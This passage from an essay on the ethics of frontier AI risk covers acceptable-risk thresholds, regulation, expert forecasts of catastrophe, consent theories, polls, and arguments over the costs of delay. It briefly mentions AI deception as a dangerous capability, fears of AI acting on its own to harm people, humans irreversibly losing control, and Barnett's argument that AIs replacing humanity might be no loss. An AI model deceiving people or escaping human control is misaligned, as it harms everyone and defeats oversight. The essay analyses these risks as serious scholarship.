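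A company that assesses each kind of risk separately can also overlook the total. A model may fall just below the company's thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation, and the company may approve it without asking whether the combined risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' published frameworks mostly lack criteria for judging combined risk.

### Who judges the residual risk

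European and American rules on AI don't set a figure for acceptable risk. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (2024), a company that offers a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, must reduce the risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act doesn't specify who should judge what is acceptable, so in practice the company decides first and the authorities may challenge its decision later.

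Frontier models come under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI, and a 2025 code of practice describes how developers can comply. Developers who sign the code set their own criteria for accepting risk. They must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and explain in a report why they went ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. They may state the risk as a range of percentages or in words such as "moderate".

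The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST does not prescribe how much risk organisations should tolerate, but it asks them to document residual risk, partly so that users know what they face. It also advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. A critic who wants a pause could quote this advice, though NIST leaves each organisation to decide what counts as sufficient.

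In aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it. An AI developer, by contrast, largely sets its own limit for a risk that falls mostly on other people, who may not have consented.

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that the risk left after a developer has taken every available precaution may still be more than society should accept. They write about robots that go on learning after they leave the factory, and compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Van Lier and colleagues consider residual risk acceptable if it is limited and justified and if people can revise their assessment of it. This works well for playgrounds, where a broken arm can lead to a better climbing frame,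 but less well for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to revise the assessment.

### Estimates of catastrophic risk

Even if people agreed on a limit, they would still need to know how large the risk is, and the published estimates measure quite different things. In a 2023 interview that Häggström cites, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. That includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors.

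In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave it 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the 78 years, 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is above HSE's limit for a risk imposed on an individual member of the public. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below that limit. Both estimates exceed the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year that ONR sets for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more.

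*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) gives more detailed estimates. They come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause various degrees of harm by late 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

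The experts first assumed that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards specific to AI. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The figure was 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6 percent for competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. When the experts assumed instead that people would take pragmatic precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

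These numbers sound close to Amodei's, but the outcomes they cover may be much milder. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and few people would call it a catastrophe for civilisation. The criteria also don't match one another. At HSE's old valuation of £1 million per death, a million deaths would come to £1 trillion, many times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have thought mainly about whichever harm was easiest to quantify. We also can't add up the 24 probabilities, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

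There are deeper reasons to distrust all such estimates. A weather forecaster who says "20 percent" every day can soon check whether it rains on a fifth of those days, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their results as summaries of expert belief. They give a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities, but this shows only how precisely they measured the average opinion, and the experts could all be wrong. People who worry about AI are probably also more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its risks, which would raise the average.

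Poor estimates don't show that the risk is low, because the true figure could be higher or lower than the experts think. HSE's policy is to demand stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm would be irreversible, and not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk. On that approach, a developer who dismisses every estimate as guesswork gives regulators a reason for more caution.

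### The Faust parameter

A few people have stated how much risk of catastrophe they would personally accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023) that he might accept a chance of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this limit his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge.

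Some readers took this for a prediction. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that 2 percent was the most risk he would accept, not his estimate of the risk. He then gave an estimate, also about 2 percent, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". His estimate depended heavily on the wording of the question. He expects AI to play some part in everything from now on, so he would give a much higher figure if asked whether AI would be involved in a catastrophe.

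Häggström presents the Faust parameter slightly differently, as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development. He declines to give his own number but says it is far below what he considers the present risk. He points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. By the same method, a 2 percent chance amounts to 160 million. But he doesn't rely on this calculation, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

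His main objection is his earlier warning that risks add up, since a developer who accepts 2 percent for one model may accept it for the next, and so may every competitor. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, so the chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

This is an objection to applying the parameter to each release separately. Aaronson proposed it as the risk to accept in a single grand bargain, and someone who would accept a 2 percent risk once can consistently refuse to accept it 35 times.

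The total may be quite different if the risks are not independent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that models of the present kind are harmless, and a 10 percent chance that every release carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. At the outset, each release has a 2 percent risk, as before. But the risk over 35 releases is only about 10 percent, because the models are probably harmless. Each safe release is also evidence that they are, and after five of them the risk from the next has dropped to about 0.7 percent. In the extreme case, there is a 2 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes the first release catastrophic, and otherwise every release is safe, so the total stays at 2 percent. Dependence can also raise the total. If at most one of the 35 releases can end in catastrophe, and each has a 2 percent chance of being that one, the total is 70 percent.

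This doesn't help a developer who applies the limit afresh to each release. Such a developer estimates the risk of the next release from everything learned so far, including the fact that everyone is still alive, and goes ahead if it is 2 percent. The chance of surviving 35 releases at that limit is then exactly 0.98³⁵, however the risks are connected, because each 2 percent already takes the earlier releases into account. When five safe releases bring the risk down to 0.7 percent, the developer treats the difference as room for a more dangerous model.

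Aviation regulators avoided this problem by setting a total acceptable risk and dividing it among the possible failures. If AI developers wanted to keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2 percent, they would have to limit the risk from each release to about 1 in 1,700. They would also have to agree on how to share the total, since each company could control only the risk from its own models.

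## May a developer expose others to risk without their consent?

A company that kept risk below a strict numerical limit might still wrong the people exposed to it if they never agreed to it. Passers-by can reasonably object to a game of darts across the pavement, however good the players are. But almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk, and they rarely ask permission first.

### The problem of paralysis

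The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that most people think it wrong to drive in a way that has a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. It is hard to say at what probability the driving becomes wrong. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm can be and still violate the rights of the person who might suffer it. If any probability, however small, violates those rights, nobody may drive through a town where other people live, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

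The obvious alternative is to go ahead if the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total risks. This rule permits driving, but it also permits sacrificing a few people for the sake of many. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Otherwise the factory has to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The release would kill ten people on average and the repair 0.9, so under this rule the manager should send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to treat one person so unfairly.

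A simple example helps compare the answers philosophers have given. A driver speeds along a country road to get himself and four passengers to the beach five minutes sooner. Ignoring the danger to the people in the car, the extra speed creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a woman walking beside the road. If she has 40 years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, she loses 21 minutes of life on average. The people in the car gain 25 minutes between them. On a simple count of total benefit, the driver may speed, even though the woman gains nothing.

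Suppose a company trains a frontier model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Someone with 40 years left to live loses about two weeks of life on average. If only total benefit matters, the company may go ahead if the model's benefits are worth more than an average of two weeks of life per person, even if they all go to a small minority. The total also depends on whether it includes people who don't exist yet. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts only people alive now. Including the 10¹⁶ people who, by one conservative estimate, could live on Earth in the future raises the figure to 10 billion.

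### Thresholds and compensation

One way to avoid paralysis is to hold that a risk below some threshold wrongs nobody. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for fatal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the speeding driver does the woman no wrong. But if 20 drivers a day do the same, she has about a 1 in 140 chance of being killed by one of them within a year, and on this view none of them has wronged her. A threshold also applies regardless of why someone imposes a risk. An ambulance driver on the way to a heart attack and a driver on the way to the beach would be equally entitled to speed past her.

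Nozick doubted that believers in rights could justify any threshold. They usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum size for harms that are certain, it is unclear why they should set a minimum probability for harms that are not. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm may differ morally from a small harm, but he finds no basis in theories of rights for deciding where to draw the line. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

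For frontier AI, the exact threshold may matter little, because the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about 1 in 260, is far above the thresholds usually proposed. That figure covers all AI, and a developer could argue that its own model's share is small enough to fall below the threshold, but each of the 20 drivers could make the same argument.

Holm also considers the view that people may sometimes infringe a right against risk but then owe compensation. A driver's insurer can pay an injured pedestrian, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk harm of a reparable kind on a scale that nobody could realistically repair. This principle fits some dangers to a whole society, such as the loss of its power grid. Extending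 it to irreparable harms would rule out risking extinction, but it would also rule out driving, since nobody can repair a death.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to balance the rights of those who impose a risk and those exposed to it by comparing a general permission with a general ban. People may impose a kind of risk if banning it would restrict their freedom too much. If permitting it would damage other people's well-being too much, they need sufficient reasons to impose it. A ban on all driving would restrict freedom too much, while a general permission to speed when late would probably do too much damage. A ban on training frontier models would directly restrict only a few companies, so under this test they would presumably need sufficient reasons to train them. Someone would then have to decide whether a cure for cancer or a lead over China was a sufficient reason.

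### Fair systems of risk-taking

Hansson starts from the same right and asks what can override it. If people had to gain from each risk they bore, the woman on the country road could forbid all traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' journeys. He therefore lets people trade risks. She accepts the risk from other people's driving, they accept the risk from hers, and everyone gains.

The risks people exchange don't have to be of the same kind. One person may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere live near a factory that makes something she uses. But Hansson also wants the exchange to be fair. He imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and prospers. Everyone gains, but he doesn't think this justifies the danger to the workers.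 He concludes that we may expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that leaves that person better off too.

This rule distinguishes ordinary driving from speeding quite well. If everyone were free to speed, the woman would save five minutes on each of her own journeys and lose an average of 21 minutes each time someone else sped past her. She would be better off with a speed limit unless she sped past other people more than four times as often as they sped past her.

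Frontier AI fits the rule less well. Hardly anyone can train a frontier model, so most people can't impose the same risk in return. They might still gain in other ways, such as through better medicine, and a risk of extinction falls on rich and poor alike. But a few owners and employees may collect much of the money, while a translator who loses her job to AI bears the same risk of extinction as they do.

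Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't specify how large a share is fair. But under the rule, a developer needs good reasons for exposing each particular person to risk, including the translator, even if the developer can show that AI is worth the risk to humanity as a whole.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to every individual. They don't add up different people's complaints. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives an example in which we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers. When an act involves risk, they have to decide whether to measure complaints by people's prospects beforehand or by what actually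 happens to them.

The philosopher Johann Frick, whose argument Rüger sets out, illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Suppose that full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8. Vaccine 1 then gives each child 8, and Vaccine 2 gives each child an average of

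0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Parents who thought only of their own child would all choose Vaccine 2. Frick agrees with them, because we could tell every child afterwards that we had done what was in their best interest. But about 1,000 children will die with Vaccine 2. Contractualists who judge by outcomes choose Vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who limps.

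Rüger finds Frick's argument "very seductive" but rejects it, partly because of a case involving a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain offers a choice. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the hostage inside, or he can shoot at the other 25, where thicker glass will stop the bullets but splinters will disfigure the hostages and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds save her. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage's prospects are worth

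10 × 25/26 ≈ 9.62

If he shoots at the others, they are worth

(25 × 9.5 + 10)/26 ≈ 9.52

Every hostage has better prospects if one of them is left to die. Rüger cannot see why letting someone die should become right just because opaque glass hides who it will be.

Judging by prospects has a similar weakness in the driving case. While the woman is alone on the road, it protects her, because she loses 21 minutes on average and nobody in the car would lose more than five by slowing down. But if 100 walkers share the same one-in-a-million chance, each loses only about 13 seconds, so the driver may speed, although he is just as likely to kill someone. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, judging by prospects also cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If the driver treated the woman justly when he set out, it is hard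 to see why he would owe her anything after he hits her.

Judging by outcomes avoids these problems but is far too strict. In a country with millions of drivers, somebody is sure to die on the roads, and that person's complaint is stronger than anyone's wish to drive to the beach, so the drive would be forbidden. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles add people's complaints together under another name, and that the rest would "rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Suikkanen proposes a compromise in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that considers both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

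A risk of extinction doesn't shrink when more people share it, because each person bears the whole chance. Even so, someone who judges an act by each person's prospects might permit imposing that risk. Suppose the company's model has a 1 in 10 chance of giving a dying patient 30 more years, an average gain of three years. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, a child with 80 years to live loses 29 days on average. On this view, the patient has the stronger claim, and the company may train the model. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10, the child loses eight years on average, and the company may not train it.

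Judging by outcomes gives an odder result. If millions of people use a model, its bad advice will almost certainly contribute to somebody's death eventually, so the model is at least as objectionable as aviation. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction will probably harm nobody. Contractualists who judge by outcomes can object to it only if they also consider probabilities.

### Informed and collective consent

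Doctors avoid most of these puzzles by asking their patients for consent. A patient who learns the risks of an operation can refuse it without stopping others from having it. Nobody can refuse the risks of a frontier model in this way, because a model that ended civilisation would end it for those who had refused too.

Hansson argued in a 2006 paper, which Häggström cites, that a procedure shouldn't be called "informed consent" if people can't opt out. But if everyone can opt out of a project that affects everyone, each person has a veto. Even if all but one in a million people agreed to the project, each of the remaining 8,000 could stop it. Neighbours could also forbid each other to drive or to heat their houses with coal. Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would halt technological progress.

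Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) doubts that such thought experiments help us judge real risks. They seem to help even less with extinction, because extinction would put everyone in the same position. Not knowing who they were wouldn't change the gamble people faced.

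Häggström thinks developers still need the public's democratic consent, partly because AI would probably disrupt work and transform society even if it killed nobody. He asks for elections in which AI risk is a central campaign issue and voters understand it well, and he saw neither condition met in August 2025. A majority vote wouldn't let the minority opt out, but people accept many other decisions with that limitation, such as where to build a nuclear power station.

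Deciding who should vote is harder. The leading Western developers are mostly American, and Swedes and Nigerians, who would bear the same risk of extinction, can't consent through an American election. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States and then binding international agreements. These agreements would give other governments a say, though not all of them answer to voters.

### The taxi and the bridge

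Häggström begins his essay with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström compares this driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has even more reason for restraint, because nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model, far more is at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people he would put at risk.

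The unknown odds and the lack of permission do seem to count against Altman. It is less clear that the higher stakes do, because the possible benefits are greater too. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1 percent chance of death takes away almost five months of life on average, about 42,000 times what the jump would save, so the driver's offer would be terrible even if it saved a whole day. But if a relative were having a heart attack and the only hospital were across the canal, you might say yes. The case shows that some risks are not worth taking, and people who disagree about AI's benefits will disagree about whether AI is one of those risks.

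Häggström concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill us all. He bases this partly on the lack of consent, but also on his view that the risk is in double-digit percentages and his belief that developers' tests cannot show it to be small. Someone who put the risk at one in a billion would have much less reason to insist on a vote.

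The fact that everyone survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that month doesn't show that the decision was right. Hansson imagines an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, she has been lucky, and few people would say she acted well.

Developers can reply that people accept many technologies that nobody voted on. No electorate approved the car or the internet in advance, and few people think their inventors wronged the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every new technology needs a referendum, but people usually come to accept a technology while they are finding out what it does. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers tested them in laboratories on dummies of many shapes and sizes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still injured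 a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers studied the accidents and made airbags safer. If the injuries had been much worse, voters could have demanded a ban. People may be able to respond in a similar way to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not to a catastrophe that kills them.

Developers can also say that the benefits of AI are widely shared, since anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, often for free. This matters a great deal under Hansson's rule, which depends on whether the people at risk get a fair share of the advantages. But using a product doesn't amount to accepting the risk from its successors. A student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution gets help from an existing model, and doesn't thereby agree to the training of a far more capable one. People who never use AI would bear the same risk of extinction as the student.

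### What the public says

Opinion polls give developers little reason to think that the public has accepted the risk. In a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

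People may say AI is moving "too fast" for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also expected AI to keep evolving, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A developer would be wrong to treat such resignation as consent.

Australians answered a more relevant question in the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Sixty-four percent said the potential risks of AI outweigh its potential benefits to society, and 34 percent said the opposite. Two years earlier, the figures were 52 and 45 percent. But the question was about society as a whole, and Hansson would also ask whether each person expected to gain.

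The polls don't show that people want to end AI development either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute works on AI policy, so it has a stake in the answers. An off switch is also easy to support in a survey that doesn't ask people to give anything up for it.

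AI risk is also probably not yet central enough to politics for an election to settle the matter. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Even voters who care may have found it hard to express their view in the November 2026 midterm elections. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither party. None of these polls included a question about whether people would accept a stated chance of catastrophe in exchange for stated benefits, the kind of question a surgeon would have to ask before operating.

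## Is stopping also a risk?

Some defenders of AI development think its critics leave out the risks of stopping, like a surgeon who doesn't tell the patient what is likely to happen without the operation. If AI could cure diseases, a halt would leave some people to die waiting for cures. A government strong enough to enforce it might also misuse its power.

### Deaths while we wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die before long without it. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because refusing to build AI, unlike refusing to play roulette, doesn't make people safe.

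Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

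The answer changes if people can wait for AI to become safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Bostrom calculates that the best time to launch is then about eight months from now, or more than nine years from now if the risk starts at 50 percent. If researchers make no progress, waiting only adds deaths, and he finds that launching at once is best even at a risk of 95 percent. He advises developing the technology quickly and then, if necessary, pausing briefly before deployment, when researchers can study the finished system.

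The short waits depend partly on a simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Among 8.2 billion people, that means about 205 million deaths in the first year of a delay, more than three times the real number. Most people have decades left and are very unlikely to die next year. With the real death rate of about 0.75 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years.

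Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a similar case for speed in *The standard case for delaying AI*. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine, so a delay of years or decades would deprive many people now alive of the chance to benefit. He accepts that delay is rational for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. But he thinks people who put the risk below about 15 percent should want AI sooner for their own sake.

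### A break-even calculation

Barnett's 15 percent is the total risk, but the case for waiting depends on how much of that risk a delay would remove. Suppose that AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, and that a year's delay would lower the chance of extinction by d. The delay costs 60 million lives and saves an average of d × 8.2 billion, so it benefits people now alive if

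d > 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0073

or about 0.7 percentage points. (The true threshold is slightly lower, because waiting costs those lives only if AI would have gone well.) If the risk is 10 percent and a year of safety research would bring it down to 9 percent, the delay is worth it, although the risk is below Barnett's limit. If the risk is 40 percent and nobody would learn anything in a year, a year's wait followed by the same launch would only cost lives.

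The threshold depends heavily on what AI would achieve and on who counts.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.7 percentage points |
| The same, but each person saved would live only 10 more years | 0.2 percentage points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 percentage points |
| AI would prevent all deaths, and 10¹⁶ future people count | 0.0000006 percentage points |

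The first row assumes a lot in AI's favor. Even a superintelligent doctor might not save everyone, and new treatments take years to test. Medical researchers would also keep using present models during a halt, so only the extra deaths that better models would have prevented count against it.

The threshold also varies from person to person. An 85-year-old American has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of dying within a year. If she considers only herself, she should want a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by about 10 percentage points. For a ten-year-old, whose chance of dying within a year is about 1 in 10,000, a cut of about 0.01 percentage points is enough. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry, though he notes that they may also care about their grandchildren.

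If future generations count, almost any improvement in safety justifies a year's delay. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 paper, whose abstract is quoted in *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste*, arguing that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. His 2026 paper considers only people now alive, but in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this disclaimer infuriating because policymakers may act on the paper's numbers anyway. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

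Counting future people has awkward results too. By the same arithmetic, a century's delay that led to about 6 billion deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on reasoning that would require such large sacrifices from the present generation. They also say governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

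Barnett objects on different grounds. He argues that AIs might replace humanity and build a flourishing civilisation of their own, and he sees no impartial reason to assume it would be worth less than ours. One reader replied that Barnett had given no evidence that it would be worth as much. Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious. If they were at best our equals, a chance that they would feel nothing would still make extinction an enormous loss. Barnett's conclusion follows only if they might also be better than us by enough to offset that chance.

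### Growth against extinction

A delay could also make people poorer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. In his example, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10 percent richer but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, they value extra money less and staying alive more. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

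How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, then in one of Jones's examples society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society shouldn't start in either case, because the cost would rise to 12 percent of consumption while the gain stayed at 10 percent.

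Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", and the results are sensitive to the assumptions. In one set of calculations in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the highest acceptable risk falls more than 800-fold when extra consumption is assumed to lose value faster.

Jones also considers a single, immediate risk of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling, society should accept a risk of about 5 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, and only 7 percent in exchange for infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to about 29 percent, because a rich person gains much more from another century of life than from more money. The economic case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits, as Bostrom's case does.

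Neither of Jones's calculations includes the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he says this may be best. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would reject. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. People could fund much of that work without delaying any cures.

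### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Pausing AI development doesn't remove the danger from models already in use. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes this danger from the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which a pause stops while it lasts. A month's pause therefore reduces the total risk only if safety researchers learn enough to make up for another month of exposure to existing models.

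Gan considers a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of it. If a developer instead puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming, the risk falls to 8 percent and each milestone arrives at most a year late. If losing control meant that everyone died, that cut of 67 percentage points would be about 90 times the reduction needed to justify a year's delay. But the scenario assumes that safety research is quite productive, and nobody has measured whether it is. If it is much less productive, reaching the same level of safety could take years.

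The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), suspect that safety work may even do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones. They think AI is in a similar position if four things are true:

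1. AI will fail at some point, killing at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument doesn't apply to every precaution, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead anyone to build a more dangerous one. But its conclusion follows from its premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

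The first is the most doubtful. An optimist may hope that safety measures will improve faster than the dangers grow. Cappelen and colleagues reply that fallible people must carry out those measures, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which doing damage does not. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will ever be perfectly safe, but a small chance of failure becomes a near-certainty only if people keep taking it, and they could stop once they reach a safe point.

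When failure is uncertain, whether chalk helps the climber depends on how likely she is to fall with it. Suppose a fall from four feet does 1 unit of harm and a fall from near the top does 1,000. Without chalk, she will certainly fall from four feet, so the expected harm is 1. If chalk gives her a 1 in 100 chance of falling from near the top, it raises the expected harm to 10. If that chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.1, and she should have the chalk.

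Even if the climber is sure to fall on the way up, it is sensible to tell her to come down. The argument therefore supports a halt at least as well as it supports neglecting safety, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible implication. The argument also loses much of its force once AI can kill everyone, because a later disaster can't do much more damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI could do worse than kill us, for instance by torturing us forever.

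Their most practical point is that AI that seems safe attracts more investment, which brings more powerful models sooner. A developer that cites its safety research as a reason to move faster should weigh the danger of the extra speed against the protection the research provides.

### The dangers of enforcing a halt

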